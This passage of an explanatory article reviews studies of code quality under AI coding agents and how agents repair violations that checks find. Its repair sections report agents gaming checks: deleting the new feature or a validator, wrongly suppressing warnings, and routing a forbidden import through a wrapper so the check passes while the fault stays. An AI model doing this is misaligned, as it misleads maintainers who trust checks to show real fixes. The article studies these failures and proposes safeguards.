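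The two versions use different scoring rules, which weakens the comparison. In the isolated version, a fix that fails any of the tests for the issue gets no points for how it runs. In the full version, it gets half the points if some tests pass and full points if "almost all" do. The rules for scoring the code are stricter in the full version, where full points require minimal changes and correct handling of unusual cases. Either difference could produce part of the result. In addition, the code score covers the logic, completeness and scope of the fix, but not whether it respects the project's architecture.

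### Evidence from real projects

Benchmarks leave out the people who review agents' work and clean up after them. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) studied 151 open-source Java projects, 74 of which had started to use coding agents. The study identified those 74 by context files and by commits that named an agent as co-author. It took monthly snapshots of each project over 13 months, with the month of adoption in the middle.

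A program called Arcan searched the snapshots for four architectural smells, which are patterns in the dependency graph that often cause trouble:

- packages that depend on one another in a cycle
- packages that depend on less stable ones
- hubs that use many other parts and that many parts use
- oversized packages

Larsen and Moghaddam then compared the change in the adopting projects with the change in similar projects over the same months, to cancel out growth common to both groups.

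The number of smells rose by 1.1% relative to the other projects, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. This is indistinguishable from no change, but the interval doesn't rule out a modest increase. Because the amount of code rose by 12.8%, smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, even though the adopting projects had no fewer smells than before. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this fall as an improvement.

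An earlier study they cite, of 806 projects that adopted the Cursor editor, seems less reassuring. Warnings from static analysis rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, notes that development sped up only temporarily, while the increases in warnings and complexity lasted. But the amount of code also grew, by 28.6%, so warnings per line hardly changed. The rise in complexity is more worrying because it was larger than the growth in code.

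*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed pull requests from five coding agents for 90 days after projects merged them. Per line of code, they needed no more follow-up work than human pull requests. But the odds that a project later reverted a change varied widely by agent, from half the odds for human changes with the best agent to 31% higher with the worst.

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about code that models wrote from scratch. Five models solved 90 programming-contest problems, and MetaGPT, a system in which several agents play roles such as architect and engineer, built whole programs from lists of requirements. More capable models wrote more bloated and more tightly coupled code. In the contest solutions, this often meant very long functions. MetaGPT divided the larger programs into separate files, but the contents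 of a file often didn't belong together.

Zhu and colleagues found that the amount of code predicted structural decay almost perfectly. The structure decayed even when the code worked, and more detailed prompts did not prevent it. To the extent that they measured decay by counting code smells, part of this link is to be expected, because more code has room for more smells.

### How both findings could be true

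Zhu and colleagues compared models with one another on new programs, while Larsen and Moghaddam compared established projects before and after the projects adopted agents. Newer models could write more bloated code than older ones without adding smells to a project that people maintain.

Agents may also make code worse mainly inside modules. A function can grow from 38 lines to 240 without adding a dependency between packages, and Arcan would then report no new smells. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest this explanation but have not tested it. They cite research in which about a third of static-analysis warnings never occurred together with an architectural smell.

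Existing structure and human review probably matter as well. The Java projects were on average more than six years old and had about 45,000 lines of code. An agent that adds a feature to such a project can follow the existing packages, and a maintainer can reject the change if it doesn't. The contest solutions, MetaGPT's programs and the programs in SlopCodeBench had neither safeguard. The low rate of new import violations in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* also comes from existing projects. Structure and review seem the most plausible explanation, but nobody has yet given agents the same tasks with and without them.

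Time could also explain some of the difference. Larsen and Moghaddam observed only the first six months after adoption, and the gap between code growth and smell growth was still widening at the end. They recommend looking again after a year or more. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study which found that a substantial share of the problems introduced by AI-written commits were still in the latest version of the code.

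Finally, an unchanged number of smells doesn't mean that agents respected each project's design. Larsen and Moghaddam had no record of what the owners intended. If `web` starts to use `data`, the shop gains a forbidden dependency but no cycle, hub or oversized package, so Arcan would report nothing.

### What to track

A team should track the total number of issues to see how much there is to clean up, and the number per 100 lines to see whether new code is better or worse than the old. The two can move in opposite directions. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analysed 65,663 Python programs written by 73 models. For OpenAI's o3, the average number of issues that the analysis tool Pylint reported rose from 6.4 per program on easy problems to 9.6 on hard ones. But the programs for hard problems were three times as long, so the number of issues per 100 lines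 fell from 52 to 26.

General measures also miss project-specific rules, so the most useful trends are often counts from the project's own checks. The shop's owners could track the number of baseline entries, files that import the raw connection, dependencies between modules, and new functions that closely resemble an existing one. If the number of these similar functions rises every month, agents are probably not finding the shared helpers, even if each duplicate was too small to block.

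DocAble shows how much work this can take when agents produce most of the code. As quality fell, the project added 747 files of its own lint rules and 102 scripts that could block a change. In 208 commits, a fix included a rule to catch the same mistake in future. The project also kept models of its intended structure and measured the share of the code they left out, which fell from 56% to about 8% over nine stages of modelling. By the end, the tests, models, documentation and checks were together about three times the size of the product's own code. This is one project's account of itself, with no comparison project, so it can't show which of these measures helped.

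A team can get its first trend without waiting months by running today's tool on one commit from each of the past twelve months, much as Larsen and Moghaddam did. It should repeat this whenever it updates the tool, because a new version that finds more clones would otherwise make the code appear to have suddenly worsened.

When a trend passes its limit, running the tool on every commit since the starting point also shows whether the rise came mostly from one large change or from many small ones.

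## Deciding which violations matter

A team that runs all these checks will probably get more findings than it has time for. One change by an agent may skip a layer, duplicate a helper function and break a naming rule. Somebody has to decide which of these faults justify delaying the change, based on how much trouble each will cause if it stays. If a change passes its tests and its design violations cause no trouble later, a busy maintainer could reasonably merge it.

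Two experiments from 2026 come close to measuring this harm. In both, an agent attempts the same task starting from code written by people and from code written by an agent.

### The same task on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, split ordinary benchmark tasks into two linked steps. Their method, CodeThread, works like this:

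1. The researchers take an issue from a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified and delete the bodies of the functions involved, leaving their names and arguments.
2. An agent rewrites the missing code from a detailed description. The result counts only if it passes the project's existing tests and doesn't already resolve the issue.
3. The same agent then tries to resolve the issue twice, once starting from the developers' functions and once from its own.

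Four models had usable results on the same 406 tasks, drawn from four benchmarks. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

| Model | On human code | On agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 |

The average loss is 5.5 percentage points, but GPT-5 lost nothing overall. The largest drop on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. On FeatBench, the smallest of the four benchmarks, Claude gained 6.2 points and GPT-5 lost 12.5, but these changes mean little because they amount to one and two tasks out of 16 shared tasks. The average loss was larger for refactoring (8.2 points) than for bug fixing (4.1 points).

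The researchers then looked at the cases in which only one of the two attempts succeeded. When the agent's functions differed from the originals in their input checks and error handling, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). Differences on four standard measures of complexity and length did not help predict which attempt had failed.

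In one C program, for example, the original function stops and reports failure to its caller when an operation goes wrong. For certain errors, the agent's version prints a message and continues. The existing tests passed with both versions, but a test for the next task failed.

Such differences explain only part of the gap. A language model examined 262 cases in which the agent's functions behaved differently and only the attempt on human code succeeded, and it traced the failure to that difference in 54 (21%). Developers wrote the follow-on task's tests for their own code, so an agent can also fail by raising a different but equally sensible error. In a real project, the new error would still be a fault if other code relied on the old one.

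CodeThread is a poor test of faults like the shop's. The agents filled in functions with fixed names and arguments, following a step-by-step description, so they had little chance to bypass a layer or duplicate a component. Its finding that complexity measures don't explain the gap is therefore weak evidence that structure doesn't matter.

### What an agent inherits from its own work

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents more freedom. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, each made of three real changes from a project's history. The agent makes all three in order, building on its own work. It also attempts the second and third starting from the developers' version of the earlier changes. Every attempt runs in a fresh session and is checked by hidden tests.

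Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of attempts at a later task. Agents solved that task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code (interval 4.1 to 7.2), and the solve rate fell for all ten combinations of system and model. Chance is unlikely to explain the loss, because on the opening task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points in the other direction.

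A maintainer also wants the earlier features to keep working. With that requirement added, the loss was 14.0 points. Pan and colleagues then separated the cases by whether the agent's starting code already failed tests for earlier tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended with all tests passing, old and new, and the differences in points:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | From developers' code | From agent's code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
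|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3 | 57.0 | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Two thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed earlier tests, and these account for about nine tenths of the loss on new tasks. Part of that loss comes from missing features rather than bad code. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the next task started without a feature it may have needed.

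Other agents copied their own mistakes. One was asked to let a Python library read its input from a string, but it split the text into lines in a way that lost the line endings. Its next task was to accept strings elsewhere in the library. It found and reused its earlier logic, and failed again. When the same agent started the second task from the developers' version of the code, it copied the correct method and passed.

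Agents almost never repaired inherited failures, but they couldn't see the tests that would have revealed them. A team that adds each finished task's tests to its test suite would catch many of these failures before the next task begins.

Where the starting code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The difference was +2.7 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1, so any harm is probably small. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams should protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing, "not reviewing agent code for style or structural drift". If they are right, most checks for layering and duplication waste a maintainer's time.

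### Why the clean cases don't settle the matter

The experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion. SWE-Maintain scores every attempt by tests, so damage to the design doesn't lower the score if the tests still pass. If an agent copies the shop's unlogged read into the checkout page, the page works and the tests pass, so the benchmark records a success and scores the code as highly as the developers' own.

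The episodes are also very short. The shop's faults do harm only when a particular kind of change comes along, such as a renamed column or a new rule about tax. If 2% of later tasks run into a given fault, the chance that at least one of the next two does is

> 1 − 0.98² = 0.04

or 4%, while over the next 100 tasks it is

> 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

or 87%. Orlanski and colleagues and Chen and colleagues followed agents over longer sequences and found that structure or existing behaviour often got worse, but neither study repeated the later tasks from human-written code.

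Most of the projects are also small. The median project has 1,744 lines of Python in 14 modules, so an agent can read all of it before starting. Layering rules exist mainly so that people can change one part of a system without knowing the rest, and a program this size hardly needs them.

The cases with clean starting code are also not a random sample. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026) point out in *Everything but the Software* that Pan and colleagues selected projects that happened to pass, instead of repairing a random set of failing ones. The result therefore can't show how much a repair would help or how widely the pattern holds.

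For the new task alone, the difference in these cases is −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. There could still be a loss of up to 3.8 points, about two thirds of CodeThread's average.

Pan and colleagues looked for properties of agents' changes that hindered the next task, such as extra lines, complexity and the number of other parts affected, but found none. However, this analysis rests on 36 cases in which only the developers' version led to success, and its intervals are very wide. For a typical increase in the number of affected parts, the data are compatible with anything from somewhat lower odds of failure to odds more than five times higher. The properties also did not include whether a change broke a rule of the project's design.

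One of their own cases shows how a design fault can stay hidden. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developer had defined the missing names once for the whole module, but the agent changed only the places its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Other code in the module then came to rely on the shared definitions, and eight of ten tests failed in the agent's version on a task unrelated to Python 3.

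### What poor structure costs people

A person may be the next to work on the code, and research on people gives more reason to worry about architecture. In *System design and the cost of architectural complexity*, Sturtevant (2013) compared parts of one company's product over eight versions. Differences in architectural complexity could account for a 50% drop in productivity and three times as many defects. Staff turnover differed by a factor of about ten.

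*Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment* (Cai, He and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,252 C++ and Java projects at Google. In projects with more tightly coupled files, more cycles between files or more misuse of inheritance, a larger share of changed lines went to bug fixes and a smaller share to new features. Cycles between packages had no significant link to either share.

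Both studies report correlations. A difficult problem can produce both complicated code and many bugs, and Cai and colleagues note that an older project may get more bug reports simply because it has more users. They also cite a case study of one project where fixing bugs and making changes took less effort after developers removed such structural problems. That is closer to evidence of cause, but the project may have improved for other reasons.

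It is also unclear how much of this applies to one skipped layer. Cai and colleagues measured coupling by propagation cost, which counts indirect dependencies as well as direct ones:

> propagation cost = direct and indirect dependencies / cells in the dependency matrix

Before the agent's change, the shop's `web` depends on three other modules directly or indirectly, `service` on two and `data` on one. These 6 dependencies fill 6 of the matrix's 16 cells, a propagation cost of 38%. The agent's import of `data` doesn't change that figure, because `web` already depended on `data` through `service`. If `audit` imported `web`, every module would depend on every module, including itself, and the propagation cost would rise to 100%. So the evidence from Google is a reason to worry much more about cycles than about shortcuts between layers.

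*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) found that developers who extended AI-assisted code were not significantly slower than those who extended code written without AI, and their own code was not significantly worse. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professionals. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant, and others then extended the results without AI. But the work took place in late 2024, when a person still wrote the code together with the assistant, so it is weak evidence about code that an agent wrote alone.

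### What messy code costs agents

Agents seem to cope well with untidy code. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made clean and messy versions of six codebases and had Claude Code attempt 33 tasks on both, ten times each. It passed 91% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92% on the messy ones. On the clean versions, it returned to files it had already edited 34% less often and used 7 to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors charge for.

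The researchers work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding untidy code, so the unchanged pass rate goes against their employer's interest. They kept the architecture the same in both versions, so the result applies to long functions, dead code and repeated logic but not to broken architectural layers.

Weaker models may be more sensitive to code quality. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), five mid-sized models broke code about 15 to 30% less often, depending on the model, when they refactored files with good quality scores. The results for Claude Sonnet were less clear.

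Tidying up doesn't necessarily make the next change easier either. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin had agents add ten features to a small Python package and then gave them an unexpected change request. Some agents also had extra sessions to clean up the code after each feature. The cleanup removed overly complex functions, but with the Gemini model only 8 of 21 runs then completed the new request, compared with 16 of 21 when the extra sessions only reviewed the code. Feature work with cleanup cost about twice as much as feature work alone. The study used only one small program, and the cleanup aimed at general measures of quality, not at rules specific to the project.

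The agents' main failures were missing features and gaps in permissions. For example, one read-only view blocked users from opening a case but still let them approve handing it over. As in the shop's logging problem, the agent enforced the rule on only some paths when it had to hold on all of them.

### Fixes after the merge

Another measure of the extra work that changes cause in real projects is how often someone has to fix them after they are merged. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed pull requests from five coding agents in popular open-source projects during 2025. They looked for later pull requests that changed at least one of the same files within 30 days, and used human annotators and a language model to decide which of these fixed a problem the original had introduced.

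Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that wrote the original change also made the fix in 70% of the fixes to agents' work.

A difference of about one pull request in 75 is small, and part of it may come from lighter review of agents' pull requests. The paper cites a finding that 61% of them have no recorded human review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* counted follow-up work per line of code over 90 days and did not find more for agents.

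We can learn little about design faults from either result, because neither study separates them from ordinary bugs. Thirty days is also a short time for a design fault to show up. If the shop adds tax to its prices six months after merging the second formatter, the repair falls far outside the window. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week, which suggests that most were for faults that people notice quickly.

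In the study, among pull requests in the same project that changed a similar number of files, one with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. A maintainer who can't read everything could start with the changes that took the agent many attempts.

### An order of priority

No study has compared different ways of ranking design faults. The following order is a judgement based on the evidence above, and parts of it rest on argument more than on data:

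1. changes to behaviour that already worked
2. broken invariants whose damage is expensive or hard to undo
3. broken layering rules
4. duplication and style

Preserving earlier behaviour comes first because the evidence for it is strongest. Agents that inherited failures rarely fixed them and did worse on the next task. A team should keep the tests for every finished task, run them on each change, and fix any failure before an agent builds on it. Passing tests is not quite enough, as CodeThread showed, so reviewers should also look closely at any change to input checks, default values or error handling, and add a test for the old behaviour if there isn't one.

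Invariant violations are best judged by the damage that would remain after someone fixed the code. The shop's owners can add the missing log call in minutes, but they can never find out who read what while it was missing. Deleted data, leaked addresses and a public data format that other companies have started to use are equally hard to undo. None of the experiments measured this kind of damage, so the second-place ranking is based on how bad the outcome would be. A serious enough violation should rank first, since a leak of customers' addresses is worse than a broken button.

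Layering violations usually do harm later, and only if someone needs to make a change that they make harder. Cycles and calls from a lower layer to a higher one deserve attention before skipped layers, because they tie more of the system together. A violation also matters more in code that other people or agents are likely to copy than in code that nobody touches. Layering may deserve second priority in a large system that many people will maintain for years, but it hardly matters in a prototype that the team will throw away next month.

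Duplication and style violations matter least. Messy code made agents slightly more expensive but no less successful, and researchers disagree about how much harm clones do. A duplicate matters more when it has to stay consistent with the original, like the shop's second formatter, because a copy that someone forgets to update eventually causes a fault in behaviour.

The ranking is for allocating people's time, so it doesn't have to determine what a program blocks. An accurate import check needs no one's attention, and the shop can let it block every new violation even though layering is only third on the list. A person has to read each warning from an LLM judge, so if there are 30 warnings and time for ten, the ones about the log should come before the ones about repeated code.

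The order also applies to faults within one change. For the shop's cache, the owners should require a fix for the missing log entries but could leave the second formatter for later. If the agent fetches products through `service` and the existing query functions, the log will be complete again and the forbidden import will no longer be needed.

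## Having the agent repair what the checks find

Once the shop's owners decide to fix the missing log entries, the cheapest option is to have the agent that wrote the cache do it. Agents are good at repairing a violation that a check has located, but they sometimes remove the feature along with the fault, or change the code so that the check passes but the fault remains.

### What to do with a finding

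A team can block the change until somebody fixes it, merge it with a warning, return the finding to the agent, or change the rule.

Blocking a merge keeps the fault out of the main code but causes delay. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a team at OpenAI that considers the delay unjustified for most faults. Its coding agent, Codex, wrote a product of about a million lines. The team enforces its layering rules automatically but has few checks that can block a merge, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Agents regularly scan the merged code for departures from the team's principles and open pull requests to repair them. Lopopolo warns that this approach would be irresponsible for a team that produces code more slowly, and admits that nobody knows yet how the design will hold up over years. Repair after merging would work for the shop's second price formatter,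 but not for the log, because its missing entries can't be recovered.

A warning leaves the decision to a person, which suits uncertain findings such as those of an LLM judge, but it has no effect if nobody reads it.

If the agent successfully repairs what a check finds, no person has to spend time on it. Sharma found that an agent using ContextCov, which reports violations while the agent works, needed 1.67 rounds of feedback on average. ContextCov's own checks found no violations of rules about commands or structure in the final patches, but they did find some violations of rules about code patterns. The average task took 422 seconds, compared with 328 without feedback. Lopopolo's team writes repair instructions into the error messages of its checks, so the agent gets them when a check fails.

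When a rule is out of date, the right response is to change the rule. An agent that repairs code to match an outdated rule can do harm. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an old context file in 20 of 80 runs, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the rewriting and led the agents to follow the existing code. But an agent that always follows the code will also preserve violations that the team wants to remove. It is safer for the agent to report the conflict and for a person to decide whether the rule or the code is wrong.

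### How much located findings help

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how well agents repair violations with and without a checker's findings. The study used 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature to a copy of one of ten open-source projects. Five were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects. These included a data-layer module that imported a web route, service code that wrote to the console, a new command without the test the project requires, and a renamed function whose callers still used the old name.

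Claude Code worked on each pull request five times with each of three models: the small Claude Haiku 4.5, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the large Claude Fable 5.1. In one set of runs, it worked alone, with instructions to review the change against the project's conventions and structure and fix any problems. In another set, it had to fix the violations found by CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the violation's location and the goal of the repair, but no patch. The agent could make a second attempt if findings remained.

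A run counted as a repair only if all the planted defects were gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there. The costs are per change and include the use of the checker, but not a licence for it:

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Cost alone | Cost with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
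| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

Sonnet, when given the checks' findings, repaired twice as many changes as Fable working alone, at about a fifth of the cost per run. The cost per successful repair, which is the cost per run divided by the share of runs that succeeded, was about $0.19 for Sonnet with the findings and $2.03 for Fable alone.

Findings helped most when the rule was not visible in the code. Without them, the models fixed visible defects, such as the broken rename, in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. They fixed violations of architecture rules in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs without findings, compared with 35 to 45 with them. These counts include some repairs that did not compile. Comments from GitHub Copilot's code review, used without project-specific instructions, did not significantly raise the repair rate of either model that received them.

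Nine free analysis tools, run with their standard settings, found only 8 of the 31 defects. Rust's compiler and linter found 6 of those. CodeAssure found at least part of every defect, but Wynter had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. So the comparison shows the value of writing the rules down, but it doesn't show that the commercial tool analyses code better. A team could add its own rules to several of the free tools.

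Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure, and the same team made the checker and the scoring program. The study measures how well agents repair faults that a checker has found. Because the defects were planted, it can't show how many faults the checker would find in ordinary work or how many of its alarms would be false.

Agents working without the findings also had different instructions and only one attempt. The second attempt can't explain most of Fable's gain, because Fable used it in only 18 of 125 runs but made 60 more successful repairs with the findings. A more serious limitation is that only four of the ten projects had instruction files for agents, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain a team could get by giving the agent the rules in writing.

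### Repair by deletion

Fable, working alone, removed the planted defects in 80% of its 125 runs. Its repair rate was 45% because in 44 runs it had also removed the new feature, usually by deleting a file the pull request had added. Sonnet did this in 31 runs and Haiku in 13. The shop's agent could do the same by deleting the cache. The forbidden import would be gone and the log complete, but the product page would be slow again.

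Deleting a feature can be sensible if it should never have existed, but the people who asked for it should decide that. If success means only that the fault is gone, every deletion counts as a success. Fable alone would then score 80% and Sonnet alone 72%, although they made almost the same number of real repairs.

Telling the agent where the fault was did not reliably prevent deletions. CodeAssure also reports when a file that the pull request added has disappeared, and Wynter repeated the experiment with this deletion check turned off. The table gives the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the feature:

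| Model | Alone | With findings, no deletion check | With findings and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The deletion check raised the share of real repairs by 15 percentage points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet. Fable's gain of 8 points could be chance, partly because some of the code it rewrote instead of deleting did not compile. The check also raised the cost per change by 13 to 42%, because agents more often needed a second attempt.

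A check for missing files does not detect a feature deleted from inside a file. Two of the Python pull requests contained a forbidden import between the service layer and the schema layer, which describes the form of the data. In 21 runs, the agent satisfied the layering rule by deleting a validator, the code that checks incoming data, when it should have moved the code. The file still existed and contained code, but nothing checked the data any more.

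### Repairing ordinary warnings

Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel's independent study, *CodeCureAgent* (2025), gave an agent 1,000 warnings that the analysis tool SonarQube had raised in 106 Java projects. The agent first decided whether each warning was justified. If so, it repaired the code; if not, it added a comment or label to suppress the warning. Checking first matters because some warnings are wrong. In one project, SonarQube reported a field as unused, but a library's generated code used it, so removing it would have broken the program.

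A program accepted the agent's change only if the project still built, the warning was gone, no new warnings had appeared and all tests passed. The program accepted 968 of the 1,000 changes. One researcher checked 291 cases by hand and judged 86% correct. Each warning took an average of four minutes and cost an average of 2.9 cents with GPT-4.1 mini, a model that is now well out of date.

Joos and colleagues also measured what each part of the acceptance check contributed. Without the tests, nine bad changes would have been accepted. Without the tests or the repeated analysis, 123 would have been accepted, and with no checks at all, 249.

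The agent was weakest at deciding which warnings to suppress. In the sample the researcher checked by hand, it had dismissed 100 warnings as false alarms, but 19 of those warnings were justified. Like a deletion, a wrong suppression clears the finding, but it leaves the fault in the code.

Most of these warnings concerned general coding rules, and about half of the changes affected a single line. Only 36 changes spanned several files, and three quarters of those were accepted. Moving the shop's database read from `web` to `service` requires editing at least two files, so design repairs will probably fail more often than repairs overall.

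### Edits to code that needs no repair

An agent that has to look for problems usually changes something. On Wynter's five correct pull requests, Haiku edited the code in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable edited it in 20 and deleted the feature in the other five. When CodeAssure reported nothing, none of the models changed anything in 75 runs, partly because these agents were told to fix findings and had none to fix.

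Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, found a similar tendency with real issues. They gave agents 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified after applying the developers' fixes, so the correct response was to leave the code alone. Agents changed it anyway in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the problem first, and to change nothing if it no longer occurred, cut its needless edits from about 40% to 12%. Telling it only to reproduce the problem made it edit more. But the fuller instruction also made the model skip needed repairs more often. It left the code alone in 94% of cases where an earlier patch had fixed the issue only partly or wrongly, up from 77%.

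With a reliable check, the team can avoid much of this dilemma by starting a repair only when the check finds a problem. The agent may still change more than it needs to. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) estimates that about 11% of the code units in agents' successful patches are unnecessary. Agents that reviewed their own patches found only about a third of this code. Human developers also leave unnecessary code, and on SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left less of it than developers did.

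### Passing the check without fixing the design

Suppose the shop checks only its four permitted pairs of modules, and the check reports that `web/product_page` imports `data/connection`. The owners tell the agent to make the check pass, and it adds a small wrapper module, `service/db_access`:

```
from data import connection

def run_query(sql):
    return connection.run(sql)
```

The product page now imports this wrapper and sends it the same database query. `web` uses `service`, and `service` uses `data`. Both pairs are on the owners' list, so the check passes. But the page still contains the query, so renaming a column still breaks it, and the read still leaves no log entry. The code is now slightly worse, because the page's dependence on the database is harder to see.

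Searching for indirect dependencies would not help, because `web` is supposed to reach `data` through `service`. The ban on importing the raw connection outside the file of query functions would catch the wrapper, but the agent could then move `run_query` into that file, which is exempt, and every import rule would pass.

A design check therefore becomes a local check once an agent works to satisfy it. The checker may read the whole codebase, but it looks for one pattern, and the agent only has to remove that pattern. Passing the check is then no better evidence about the rest of the design than the shop's passing tests were about the original cache. The deleted validators are a real example. The code followed the layering rule, but the program had lost the behaviour that needed the import.

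Findings can also narrow an agent's attention. One of Wynter's pull requests added a required argument to a function but left four existing calls without it. CodeAssure reported only one of those calls. In four of five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, although it had fixed the whole defect every time when working alone. Wynter suggests asking the agent to look for related problems too. To avoid needless edits, the agent could report these problems and wait for approval before fixing them.

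Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, gave an agent reports and quality scores from CodeScene, a commercial analysis tool, as the agent refactored 24,620 short programs. The share of refactorings that passed the tests and improved the score rose by 21 to 26 percentage points. The agent also introduced new coupling problems and used three to five times as many tokens. The researchers used the same score to guide the agent and grade its work, and one of them works for CodeScene, so the gain is weaker evidence of better design than it appears.

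### Safeguards for automatic repair

The agent must not be able to edit the rules, the baseline or the program that runs the check during repairs either. Wynter made the rule files read-only. On OpenAI's team, by contrast, Codex writes the custom linters and often merges its own pull requests, which saves people's time but gives up that protection.

Making the rule files read-only doesn't stop an agent from adding suppression comments, because those go in the code it edits. A check should flag every new suppression and require a person to approve it.

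The team also needs tests that show the repair didn't remove the feature. For the shop's cache, a test could load the product page twice and confirm that the second load doesn't query the database for the product. This test would fail if the agent deleted the cache. The team should write it before the repair starts, and a person should approve any change to it. Banning all changes to tests would go too far, since the agent that Joos and colleagues built once correctly repaired a test that mishandled Windows line endings.

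The agent should also be able to compile its work. Wynter's agents had no compiler, and 50 of the 851 apparent repairs Wynter examined did not compile. All 50 were in Rust or C++.

After every repair, the team should rerun all its checks on the whole system, not just the check that raised the finding. The checks should also work in different ways, so that one trick can't satisfy them all. A monitor on the raw connection would catch the shop's wrapper wherever the agent put it, because it detects unlogged reads, not imports. Rerunning CodeAssure found none of the four broken calls, but the free tool Pylint had detected all four.

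An empty list of violations is reassuring only if the tool could analyse the code. *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (Zhang, 2026) examined 240 files from four JavaScript and TypeScript projects. A reference analysis could fully establish the dependencies of only 166 of them. The number ranged from 13 of 60 files in one project to 59 of 60 in another. A file the tool can't analyse should therefore fail the check until somebody has looked at it.

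A pass also applies only to the code that was scanned, so it no longer counts if an agent edits a file afterwards. Zhang's prototype ties each result to the exact code, rules and baseline used to produce it. It rejected all 54 constructed cases in which something did not match and accepted 54 valid ones. These cases show that the mechanism works, but not how often a team would need it.

Repair attempts need a limit. In the study by Joos and colleagues, the agent proposed an average of 1.5 changes for each warning it fixed. For each warning it failed to fix, it proposed an average of 14 changes and spent 21 cents, about seven times the overall average cost. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) had Codex and Claude Code refactor the same code repeatedly and found that most of the improvement came in the first pass. Later passes added code and coupling without matching gains in quality.

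Two or three repair attempts are probably enough before a person takes over. In six of Wynter's runs, the checker reported that the feature had disappeared, but the agent did not restore it in its remaining attempt. In such cases, a person can restore the feature, redesign it or decide that the rule needs an exception.
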